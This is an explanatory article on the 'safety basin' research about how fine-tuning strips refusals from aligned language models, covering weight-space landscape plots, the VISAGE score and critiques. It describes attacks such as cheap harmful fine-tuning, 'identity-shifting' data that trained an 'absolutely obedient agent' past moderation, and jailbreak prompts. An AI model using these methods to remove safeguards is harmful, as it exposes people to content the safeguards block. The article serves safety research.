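# The safety basin hypothesis: safety in the weights of language models and the risk of fine-tuning

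## Fine-tuning, refusals and how safety is mapped in weight space

The safety basin hypothesis tries to explain why language models that refuse harmful requests can stop refusing after a little further training. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that such models keep refusing after limited random changes to their weights, but abruptly lose their safety when the changes are larger. They argue that harmful training moves a model out of this safe region, the "basin". The idea draws on experiments on how further training damages safety and on an older technique for mapping neural networks.

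### Weights, alignment and fine-tuning

The text a language model produces depends on a long list of numbers called its weights, or parameters. Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta released in 2023 and which appears throughout this literature, has about seven billion of them. The list gives the coordinates of a single point in a space of seven billion dimensions, which researchers call weight space. Any training moves the model from one point to another. The difference between the two points is also a list of seven billion numbers, and it has a length and a direction, like an arrow on a map.

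Developers first train a base model to continue text. They then train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them, typically using written examples of good answers and human ratings of the model's own answers. This second stage is called alignment, and it produces an aligned model. If a user asks Llama-2-7b-Chat for a tutorial on creating and distributing viruses, it replies that it cannot fulfil the request. The base model lacks this safeguard. This learned refusal depends on the same weights as everything else the model does.

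Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job. Each training example has a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user's message u and the answer a that the trainer wants. If θ stands for the current weights, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ that makes the wanted answers more probable:

minimise over Δθ: Σ −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

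The sum runs over the training examples, so the expression doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse unless those examples contain refusals. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights, trains small matrices and adds their product to the frozen weights.

How much someone can change a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who holds the weights can choose the training method and its settings, copy the model, or add noise to it. A fine-tuning API (application programming interface) gives a customer much less control. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer builds a dataset, uploads it, creates a training job and evaluates the result. The provider trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer access to the new model but not to its weights. Even so, Stanford HAI (2024) warned that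 these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But a provider can still fix a hosted model for everybody at once after release, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the developers who adopt it, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

### What fine-tuning did to refusals in 2023

The puzzle comes from experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. (Pin-Yu Chen of IBM co-authored both this paper and the safety basin paper.) They fine-tuned the aligned models GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's API, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, with direct access to its weights. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every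 answer from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that received a 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
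| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training.

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20. The same attack took five weight updates on Llama 2. The test instructions did not overlap with the ten examples, so the models had become willing to answer harmful requests in general. OpenAI's screening of training data did not stop the attack at the time. Mixing 100 examples of refusals with 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% before fine-tuning.

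The identity-shifting data is hard to classify as either harmful or benign. Its ten examples trained the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to open its replies to innocent requests with a fixed phrase of compliance. None of them contained a harmful answer, so the attack counts as benign fine-tuning if that term means fine-tuning on data without harmful answers, though its purpose was plainly hostile. Qi and colleagues called the data implicitly harmful, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor their own GPT-4 grader flagged it.

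People use Alpaca and Dolly to make models more helpful, and neither was built as an attack. Fine-tuning on them did less damage, but it still weakened safety in every combination that Qi and colleagues tried. Requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning got through more often than others. With Alpaca on Llama 2, a higher learning rate (larger steps through weight space) and smaller batches generally did more harm, which the researchers attributed to larger and less stable updates. This was an early hint that how far a model moves through weight space might matter.

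These results are about older models, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions. OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. New customers lost access in May 2026, and active existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still treats resistance to harmful fine-tuning as a research goal for open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists the erosion of guardrails by benign data as an accident risk, although its wording follows the 2023 abstract so closely that it hardly counts as separate evidence. In 2026, researchers were still testing how fine-tuning on benign data affects safety.

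Developers used thousands to millions of examples to teach these models to refuse, yet five updates undid much of that training. Qi and colleagues inferred from this asymmetry that alignment makes only fairly shallow changes to a model. For fine-tuning on benign data, they suggested that the model forgets its earlier training, or that being helpful conflicts with being harmless. Neither suggestion describes where in weight space a model keeps refusing, or how far its weights can move before it stops, which a map of safety in weight space could show.

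### Drawing a landscape

The mapping technique predates language models of this kind. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) took a network's random starting weights and its trained weights, and computed the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) at points along the straight line between them. In most of their networks, the loss fell smoothly along the line, which they took as a sign that training meets few serious obstacles. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) found that in larger, more modern networks the loss stays high until close to the end of the line. The general conclusion drawn from the earlier plots did not hold up, though the plots remained useful.

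Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, developed these plots into the detailed surfaces that later work imitates. They started from one trained network, picked two random directions, and computed the loss on a fine grid along both. They also found a way to scale the directions so that plots of different networks can be compared.

A safety landscape replaces the loss with a measure of how often the model gives in. In its simplest form it is a function of one number:

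f(α) = S(θ + αd)

Here θ is the aligned model's weights, d is a direction in weight space, α is how far to move along it, and S is a safety score. At α = 0 the model is unchanged. For each other value of α, researchers copy the model, shift the copy's weights by αd, give it the same harmful requests, and plot its score. This requires access to the weights, so API customers cannot make this plot for a hosted model, though the provider can.

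Peng and colleagues use the attack success rate (ASR) as S. The ASR is the percentage of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse, so a lower ASR is safer. They take 80 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and search each reply for stock refusal phrases. A reply with no such phrase counts as a successful attack. With 80 requests, reclassifying one reply moves the ASR by 1.25 percentage points.

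ASR measures something different from the 2023 harmfulness rate, so the two sets of percentages should not be compared directly. The keyword check is quick, but it only measures refusal, not whether the answer would help anyone do harm, so a string of nonsense counts as a successful attack. The check can also mistake other output for a refusal. When Peng and colleagues gave the Llama 2 base model the chat version's system prompt, the model sometimes just repeated the prompt, and the check counted this as a refusal.

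The choice of d gives three kinds of plot.

For a random direction, the researcher draws every entry of d from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), without using training data. The plot then shows how the model responds to increasingly large noise.

A plot along the line between two models uses d = θ′ − θ, where θ and θ′ are the weights of the first and second models. The plot shows the first model at α = 0, the second at α = 1, and the average of their weights at α = 0.5. If the first is a base model and the second is the aligned model made from it, d is the alignment direction. If the first is an aligned model and the second is a fine-tuned copy, the line follows the net change from fine-tuning, though the actual training path may have curved.

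With two directions, the function becomes f(α, β) = S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂), and its plot is a surface. Both directions may be random, or they may lead from one aligned model to two different fine-tuned versions of it. In the second case, the directions are rarely at right angles. Peng and colleagues therefore subtract from the second direction its component along the first, then rescale the remainder to the first direction's length. They use 20 steps on each axis, so one surface takes about 400 altered copies of the model and some 32,000 replies.

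Any such picture leaves out nearly all of the weight space. Li and colleagues acknowledged this for their own loss surfaces. The curvature visible on a random slice is a weighted average of the curvatures of the full surface, so a slice can look like a smooth bowl even if the surface bends downwards in other directions. They checked their plots against the extreme curvatures of the full surface and found little hidden downward curvature in the regions that looked like bowls. That check covered the loss of image classifiers, and its result may not hold for refusals in a language model.

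### Putting every layer on the same scale

A random direction needs a sensible length for α to be meaningful, because the size of a network's weights is partly arbitrary. Li and colleagues explain that in a common type of network, one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10, divide those of the next by 10, and get a network that behaves identically. But adding the same amount of noise to both versions may badly disrupt the layer with small weights and barely affect the layer with large ones. A plot without scaling could therefore make one of two equivalent networks look fragile.

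Peng and colleagues deal with this layer by layer. They take the part of the random direction that belongs to layer i, set it to length one, and multiply it by the size of that layer's own weights:

dᵢ → (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

The double bars denote the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A layer with norm 50 gets a random shift of length 50, and a layer with norm 2 gets one of length 2. Multiplying these shifts by α = 0.1 reduces them to 5 and 0.2, a tenth of each layer's norm. The total shift is then also a tenth of the norm of all the model's weights. Plots along the line between two models don't need this rescaling, because the difference between the models already has a definite length.

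Scaling by layer is a coarser version of the method Li and colleagues recommended, which scales each filter separately. A filter is roughly the group of weights that feeds a single neuron. In their comparison, scaling by layer was less accurate, and in one case it made the network with the worse test error look flatter. They were studying how well small image classifiers generalise, so it remains open which scaling suits a safety landscape.

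### Random directions in seven billion dimensions

On a sheet of paper, two arrows drawn at random often point in roughly similar or roughly opposite directions. In a space with many dimensions this almost never happens. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Goldstein and Studer, in *PhaseMax* (2016), proved that for two random directions in n dimensions the average size of the cosine, ignoring its sign, is very close to

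√(2 / (πn))

√(2/(πn)) is about 0.08 for n = 100, 0.0008 for a million dimensions, and 0.00001 for seven billion weights. In the last case, the angle differs from a right angle by about 0.0005 degrees.

Peng and colleagues use this result to treat their two random directions as perpendicular without further adjustment. The result also holds when only one direction is random, because a Gaussian draw is equally likely to point in any direction. The other can be fixed in advance, for instance as the change that a particular fine-tuning run made to the weights. Scaling by layer makes the draw somewhat less symmetric, but if typical weights are of similar size across layers, the order of magnitude stays the same. A step of length 1 in a random direction therefore usually moves the model only about 0.00001 along any given fine-tuning direction, forwards or backwards.

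When Li and colleagues projected the paths that networks take during training onto two random directions, the plots showed almost no movement, because the random directions were nearly perpendicular to the paths. Two directions computed from the path itself captured between 40% and 90% of its variation. Peng and colleagues so drew their fine-tuning paths along the line from the aligned model to the fine-tuned one. The near-perpendicularity also matters when researchers use plots along random directions as evidence about fine-tuning.

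## The case that aligned models sit in a safety basin

Peng and colleagues report that an aligned model sits in a basin in weight space, rather than on a sharp point where a small change to the weights in any direction would make it less safe. They acknowledge that one might expect a sharp point after the 2023 experiments, which showed that five updates can undo a model's refusals.

### A flat floor and a steep edge

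The researchers first measured the attack success rate (ASR) along the line between the weights of the Llama 2 base model and those of Llama-2-7b-Chat. As expected, the ASR was much lower at the chat end. Surprisingly, with the chat model's own prompt format, it stayed equally low in the area around the chat model.

That line is special because alignment moved the model along it, so they also tried random directions. They used four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2, and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model that other developers made from the Llama 2 base model. Each model kept its default system prompt, except Llama 3, which had none and was given Llama 2's. The models always picked the most probable next word, so the replies involved no randomness. The requests, scoring and grid were the same as before.

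In all four models, the ASR stayed close to its starting value for some distance around α = 0, then rose almost in a single step. Beyond the step, the models had lost their safety entirely. Each model's basin appeared in plots along one random direction and along two, though the basins differed in depth and width.

This picture is more hopeful than the sharp point because the models around the aligned model refuse just as reliably, and some of them may be better at a customer's task. Peng and colleagues argue that a flat region gives developers more chances to find a model that is both safe and useful. The picture also suggests that harmful fine-tuning makes a model unsafe by moving it out of that region. If the region's edge is a property of the aligned model, a developer could measure the risk before seeing any customer's data.

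### Checks on the shape

The keyword check counts gibberish as a successful attack, so the steep edge may only mark the point where noise makes the model incoherent.

Peng and colleagues printed Llama 2's replies to a request for the virus tutorial and to an arithmetic problem about a startup's spending, at five points along one random direction. The unchanged model (α = 0) refused to write the tutorial and solved the problem correctly. At α = −0.25 it still solved the problem, but it started writing the tutorial. At α = 0.25 it refused the tutorial but failed to solve the problem, replying that the question lacked information. At α = −0.5 and α = 0.5 both replies were incoherent.

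At some values of α, then, the model writes normally but no longer refuses. The researchers confirmed this by measuring perplexity, which reflects how predictable a text is, on 80 ordinary questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Llama 2 remained fluent at points where its attack success rate was high, and broke down only beyond |α| = 0.4.

The tutorial at α = −0.25 gives little real instruction. Its first step is to identify "the needs of the person or organization you are trying to help", but the keyword check still counts it as a successful attack. A second grader is therefore important. Peng and colleagues repeated the measurement with Llama Guard 2, a classifier with 8 billion weights that labels replies as safe or unsafe based on their content, and found a similar basin. Both graders also showed a similar basin on the harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' study. This is decent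 evidence that the basin isn't an artefact of the keyword list or of AdvBench, but all of it comes from Llama 2.

They also compared Llama 2's 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight chat models and found a wider basin in the larger one, but two models from one family are too few to establish that basins widen with size. They suggest that developers could aim for a wide basin in training.

Finally, Peng and colleagues compared safety with ability by testing Llama 2 on three subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions: abstract algebra, high school US history and US foreign policy. They used the same random direction for all three. Accuracy changed gradually, with no flat region or sudden step, and the curves differed between subjects. They concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety.

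That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The paper's abstract describes ability as peaking at the unchanged model and then declining, but its appendix reports a peak in algebra at α = 0.2 and slightly better foreign policy scores at α = 0.15. Part of the contrast may come from the measures. Exam questions vary in difficulty, so a model that slowly gets worse will fail them a few at a time. The 80 harmful requests are much more alike, so a model with a weakened tendency to refuse could stop refusing most of them at about the same point. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, a later paper, also reports basins for mathematics and coding.

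### Fine-tuning as a route out of the basin

To connect the landscape with fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Vicuna on 10, 50 and 100 of the harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' study. They used full fine-tuning for five epochs (passes through the data) and kept each model's system prompt the same throughout, so that a change of prompt could not explain the results. In a further run they mixed the 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones from an earlier study by Bianchi and colleagues, and trained for ten epochs. This table gives the ASR on all 520 AdvBench requests:

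| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 harmful examples | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| 50 harmful examples | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| 100 harmful and 100 safe examples | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Ten harmful examples caused most of the loss of safety, much as in 2023. In the bottom row, the mixed runs went through the harmful examples twice as many times as the harmful-only runs, yet both models ended up at least as safe as they were before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues had less success with an equal mix of safe and harmful examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two studies used different models, safe examples and grading, so it is hard to say why adding safe examples worked so much better here.

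Peng and colleagues explain both outcomes with the basin. They saved the model after every epoch and marked each saved copy, or checkpoint, on a landscape. Random axes would barely register the path. The standard alternative, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the checkpoints vary most, but they judged it too expensive for models with seven billion weights. So they used the line from the aligned model θ to the final fine-tuned model θ′. With d = θ′ − θ, the usual projection puts the checkpoint from epoch t at

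αₜ = (θₜ − θ) · d / ‖d‖²

The dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries. The formula gives the position of the point on the line closest to the checkpoint. For Llama 2, they added a second axis for the model trained on the mixture and computed the ASR over the whole plane. The harmful-only run moves further from the aligned model with each epoch and ends outside the region of low ASR, while the mixed run ends inside it.

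It is easy to read too much into this plot. The aligned model is always at 0 and the final model at 1, so the plot shows some movement away from the start whatever happened in training. The intermediate checkpoints generally lie off the plane, so the surface height beneath a checkpoint is the ASR of a nearby model, which may behave differently from the checkpoint itself.

A more serious problem is that these axes run through the fine-tuned models themselves. The edge of the basin on this surface is the place where the ASR rises, so a fine-tuned model that still refuses will land in a low region and one that complies will land in a high one, more or less by definition. The basin would explain the damage only if the edge found with random noise indicated where fine-tuning becomes dangerous, and the surface through the fine-tuned models contains no random direction. Peng and colleagues also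 don't report how far each run moved the weights. The model trained on the mixture may have stayed safe because it moved less, or because it moved in a different direction.

### VISAGE, a score for the basin

Peng and colleagues condensed the landscape into a single number, VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". It is the average safety margin over randomly altered copies of a model:

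VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α, β, …)], subject to S < S_max

E stands for the average, and S is the ASR at a given point, so S_max is 100. The formula has one coordinate (α, β and so on) for each random direction in the landscape, and each coordinate is drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. The range stops there because the models were completely broken beyond it.

In practice they use landscapes with a single direction, which take less compute and gave the same ranking of the four models as landscapes with two. They tried eight directions on Llama 2, found that the average of three was close to the final value, and settled on three. With 80 requests at each of 20 steps in each direction, a score takes roughly 4,800 replies.

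The condition at the end of the formula looks minor, but it decides what the score measures. Take an idealised basin with an ASR of 0 wherever |α| is below 0.3 and 100 everywhere else. The safe stretch covers 60% of the range. If every point counts, the score is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

and a basin of half-width 0.4 would score 80. A wider basin gets a higher score, as one would want. But read literally, S < S_max excludes every point where the ASR is exactly 100. Only the safe stretch is left, its margin is 100 throughout, and the score is 100 whether the half-width is 0.3, 0.4 or 0.01.

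The literal reading also makes the score overly sensitive to small changes. Suppose one reply in 80 at each point outside the basin happens to contain a refusal phrase. The ASR at those points is then 98.75, so they count again, and the score drops from 100 to 60.5 even though the model has become very slightly safer.

The instructions that Peng and colleagues released with their code give a command for producing the landscape and the score, but don't specify which version they computed. The published numbers fit the literal reading better. Llama 2 scores 85.32. If every point counted, a step-shaped basin would need a half-width of about 0.43 to reach that score, which is past the point where the model stops writing fluently. Yet Llama 2 was fluently accepting harmful requests well inside that distance, at least along the direction they examined. This evidence is only suggestive, because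 real basins have sloping edges and the score averages three directions.

The paper that introduced VISAGE describes it as an average depth within the safety basin and leaves separate measures of width and smoothness to future work. Depth is useful to know, but if fine-tuning causes harm by moving a model past the basin's edge, developers most need to know the distance to that edge. VISAGE barely reflects this distance because it excludes the fully unsafe points.

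### How well the score predicts damage

Peng and colleagues say that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning a model before anyone fine-tunes it. Their evidence is that Llama 2 scores higher than Vicuna, 85.32 against 73.26, and has a lower attack success rate after both are trained on the same harmful data.

That comparison covers two models. After 100 harmful examples they differ by 1.3 percentage points, or about seven replies out of 520, and on the smaller set of 80 requests both reach 100%. The gaps after 10 and 50 examples are larger, around 4 points each, and in the same direction. But the results have no error bars, and the difference between 85.2% and 89.2% would matter little to anyone deciding whether to offer fine-tuning.

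Vicuna's score is uncertain as well. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model with the same default prompt scores 77.37. The 73.26 also appears in the paper's opening illustration, where it seems to be Llama 2's score with two random directions, so it may be in Vicuna's row by mistake. Using 77.37 keeps the two models in the same order but shrinks the gap between them from about 12 points to about 8.

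A bigger problem is that the ordinary ASR, a much simpler measure, already shows Vicuna to be weaker than Llama 2. Before any fine-tuning, Vicuna answered about 13 of the 520 harmful requests and Llama 2 about one. VISAGE ranks Llama 3 first, then Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. The ordinary ASR gives the same order except that it swaps Llama 3 and Llama 2, which are one reply apart. Peng and colleagues argue that the starting ASRs are too close together to be informative and that VISAGE captures something more. That may be true, but to show it they would have needed to fine-tune Llama 3 and Mistral too, and preferably some models on which the two measures clearly disagree.

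### System prompts and jailbreaks

A system prompt leaves the weights alone, yet it can change the landscape a great deal. Peng and colleagues computed VISAGE for six models under several prompts, including these:

| Model | Own default prompt | No prompt | Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 85.32 | 80.68 | 85.32 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | (has none) | 81.10 | 90.40 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 74.11 | 20.78 | 85.66 |
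| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 73.69 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.03 | 56.13 | 80.18 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.62 |

Mistral v0.1's VISAGE score falls by more than 53 points without its prompt. The score therefore describes a model together with its prompt, which complicates the comparison between Llama 2 and Vicuna. Llama 2's default prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna's contains only an instruction to give helpful, detailed and polite answers. When both models use Llama 2's prompt, the gap narrows to 3.7 points.

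Peng and colleagues also claim that Llama 2's prompt improves safety in every model. This is true compared with using no prompt, but compared with the models' own default prompts, it lowers Mistral v0.2's score by more than 8 points and Vicuna v1.3's by nearly 2. Even a safety prompt that other researchers had optimised for Mistral v0.2 scored 75.53, below that model's default. A role-play prompt that told the model it was an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", like the identity-shifting data of 2023, cut Mistral v0.1's score to 52.65 but slightly raised the scores of Llama 2 and Vicuna v1.5.

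One of the Vicuna models had no basin when it was run without a system prompt. Its original weights were at a local peak of the attack success rate, so small random changes to them made the model refuse more often. Peng and colleagues suspect that its developers rarely trained it without a system prompt. The basin they call universal therefore depends, for at least one model, on the system prompt.

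Jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get past a model's refusals, produced a similar pattern. The researchers took jailbreaks that had worked on Llama 2 and Vicuna from a public collection and tried them on copies of the models with altered weights. Some slightly altered copies resisted much better than the originals, presumably because the attacks had been tuned to the original weights. Adding a little noise to the weights before each reply could therefore serve as a crude defence, though Peng and colleagues note that attackers could tune their prompts against several altered copies at once. The collection held only six such prompts for Llama 2, four of which worked on the unchanged model, so each prompt accounts for almost 17 percentage points of the measured success rate.

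## The objection that random noise does not resemble fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues found the basin by adding random noise to a model's weights, which barely moves them in the direction that fine-tuning does. A model could therefore tolerate a lot of noise and still stop refusing harmful requests after very little training. Later work has tested this possibility and questioned whether the basin is specific to safety.

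### Basins for mathematics and coding

In *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Huanran Chen, Zeming Wei and colleagues repeated the noise experiment on chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured safety with AdvBench, general knowledge with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K (school word problems) and coding with HumanEval (short programming tasks). They found a basin for all four abilities.

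In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 100% with random noise added to each weight, up to a standard deviation of 0.001. Mathematics and general knowledge scores held steady at 84% and 76% up to 0.0015. Coding had a less clear plateau, slipping from 88% to 74% as the noise rose to 0.004, then dropping to zero by 0.006.

Larger models had wider basins. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, barely had a basin, while the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. The safety basin was as wide as the general-knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral.

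These results contradict Peng and colleagues' conclusion from MMLU that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. When they scored Qwen by the probability it gave to the right answers, the method they say Peng and colleagues used, the curve was smooth. The basin appeared only when Qwen wrote out an answer and they marked it right or wrong. This may not be the whole explanation, since Peng and colleagues reported accuracy, which also counts right answers, but the Qwen results do show how much the shape depends on the measure.

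The basin might just be a thresholding effect. A model that always picks the most probable next word will write the same text until noise makes a different word the most probable. A steady change in probabilities could then look like a basin with a flat floor and a steep edge.

Chen and colleagues reply that the text does change inside the basin. They asked nine noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a strategy to hack a government database. All nine refused, but the wording varied and one copy offered cybersecurity advice instead. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the noise changes nothing. However, a refusal can be worded in many ways, and a model whose tendency to refuse weakened steadily would also keep refusing until that tendency fell below some threshold. The example also covers only one request, and its noise level of 0.01 is hard to reconcile with the coding test,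 in which the same model had stopped working at 0.006.

Researchers even disagree about whether aligned models tolerate random noise. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that light noise raises the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as does quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. They suspect a sharp boundary between refusal and compliance. The two accounts could both be right, because enough noise will push any model out of its basin, but a claim that a model tolerates noise is of little use without the noise level.

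### Directions of equal length

Chen and colleagues then compared random directions with two other kinds, stretching each to the same length so that only the direction differed.

Researchers found the basin by moving the model's weights in random directions. From 100,000 random samples, they concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. But fine-tuning directions are such a tiny share of all directions that a random sample would almost certainly miss them.

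To find the worst-case direction, they used gradients to search for the change of a given length that did the most damage. In every model, all four abilities had already collapsed at the smallest step plotted in that direction.

Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official further-trained version, looked much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca gave a narrower and steeper basin. (Chen and colleagues call only the first direction "benign", though Alpaca isn't harmful data either.) Ten training steps on harmful AdvBench data gave a direction along which safety collapsed early, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

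They found a similar pattern with data from Betley and colleagues, who had shown that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The safety basin was much narrower along the direction from insecure code than along the one from secure code, but the MMLU basins were about equally wide.

The distances that the weights actually moved are just as telling:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance in weight space |
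|---|---|
| Random noise at the edge of the basin | 251 |
| To Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Harmful AdvBench data, ten steps | 0.071 |

The harmful run covered less than 1/3,000 of the distance that the model can move in a random direction and remain safe. By this measure, every run in the table stayed inside the basin. A model can therefore become unsafe without moving beyond the radius found with random noise. If harmful fine-tuning carries it over an edge, that edge must be thousands of times closer in some directions than in most others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly suggests, based on Peng and colleagues' runs with mixed data, that the composition of the data affects the direction in which fine-tuning moves the model.

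### What tolerance of noise can guarantee

Chen and colleagues nevertheless derive a guarantee from noise tolerance that holds in every direction, including the worst. It uses a technique called randomized smoothing, which replaces the model's safety score with the average score p over copies with Gaussian noise of level σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance D, then

p(after) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(before)) − D/σ)

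Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original weights, and fine-tuning shifts the cloud. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so their average scores must be similar.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and a smoothed safety score of 0.9. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the guaranteed score stays above 0.5 only while D is below 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038. The harmful run moved 18 times that far and the gentler Alpaca run about 65 times, so the guaranteed score for both is practically zero. Chen and colleagues also list a larger guaranteed radius of 0.01, which would need a smoothed score of about 0.9996, but none of their fine-tuning runs stayed within that radius either.

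The tolerated noise, by contrast, has a length of about 0.003 × √7,600,000,000 ≈ 260 in a model with 7.6 billion weights. (The paper's figure of 251 corresponds to seven billion weights.) The gap is large because the noise typically moves the model only 0.003 along any given direction, whereas all of fine-tuning's movement is along one direction.

The guarantee also applies only to the noise-averaged model. The fine-tuned model itself could be unsafe even if most models with nearby weights are safe, so a provider would have to add noise to the model's weights when running it to benefit from the guarantee.

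Because the guaranteed distance grows in proportion to σ, Chen and colleagues looked for a way to widen the basin. Their optimiser adds Gaussian noise to the weights at every training step, which favours weights that still perform well after small changes. They used it to train a small model with 127 million weights, then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca with a standard optimiser. Its loss on the kind of text it was first trained on rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model trained with a standard optimiser throughout. This is some evidence that models more tolerant of noise are also more resistant to fine-tuning, although neither model had any safety training.

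They go further and claim that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning. Their own results contradict this for noise and fine-tuning that move the weights the same distance. In a shorter experiment, fine-tuning a conventionally trained model on ordinary web text raised its loss from 3.05 to 8.53. Random noise that moved the weights a hundred times as far raised it only to 7.41.

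### A few sharp directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use curvature to explain how a model can withstand so much noise and so little training. They measure the loss of safety as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal safe answers. For a small weight change Δθ, this is approximately

loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The Fisher information matrix, F, measures how strongly small weight changes affect the probabilities of the model's answers. It can be broken down into perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. Springer and colleagues estimated F for two small models from 100 safe answers, one block of weights at a time. In every block, a few directions had high curvature and the rest had almost none.

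For a random step of length η in a model with n weights, the expected loss is

η² Tr(F) / (2n)

where Tr(F), the trace, is the sum of all the curvatures. Suppose a model has a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in ten directions and zero in the others. The trace is 1,000, so a random step of length 1 costs 1,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.0005 on average. A step of the same length along one of the sharp directions costs ½ × 100 = 50, which is 100,000 times as much. A random step would have to be about 316 times longer to do the same damage. The same model can therefore have a wide basin in random plots and a cliff in the worst-case plot.

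This doesn't yet explain why benign fine-tuning would find the sharp directions. Springer and colleagues consider a run that starts out almost perpendicular to them. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and t is the training time, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g + smaller terms

The first term is a straight line that avoids the sharp directions. The second term bends the path because the gradient changes as the model moves. If the bend points partly into a sharp direction, the displacement in that direction grows as t². The loss depends on the square of the displacement, so the loss grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply the early damage by 16. A defence that removed the dangerous part of the first update could therefore still fail later in the run.

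The argument assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal safe answers, that training proceeds in infinitely small steps, and that the bend into the sharp directions has some minimum strength. Even under these assumptions, the published proof has a gap. It subtracts an error term that can be as large as t³, which exceeds t⁴ when t is small, so the bound can fall below zero. Springer and colleagues also didn't measure the bend in a real model, because doing so requires too much computation. The t⁴ law is best treated as a conjecture, and their claim that safety loss is inevitable goes beyond the evidence.

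Their experiments tested a simpler idea, an overlap score that computes ΔθᵀFΔθ from compressed versions of F and of the actual weight change. A high score means fine-tuning has moved the model along directions that matter for safety. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and an AI judge graded the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5.

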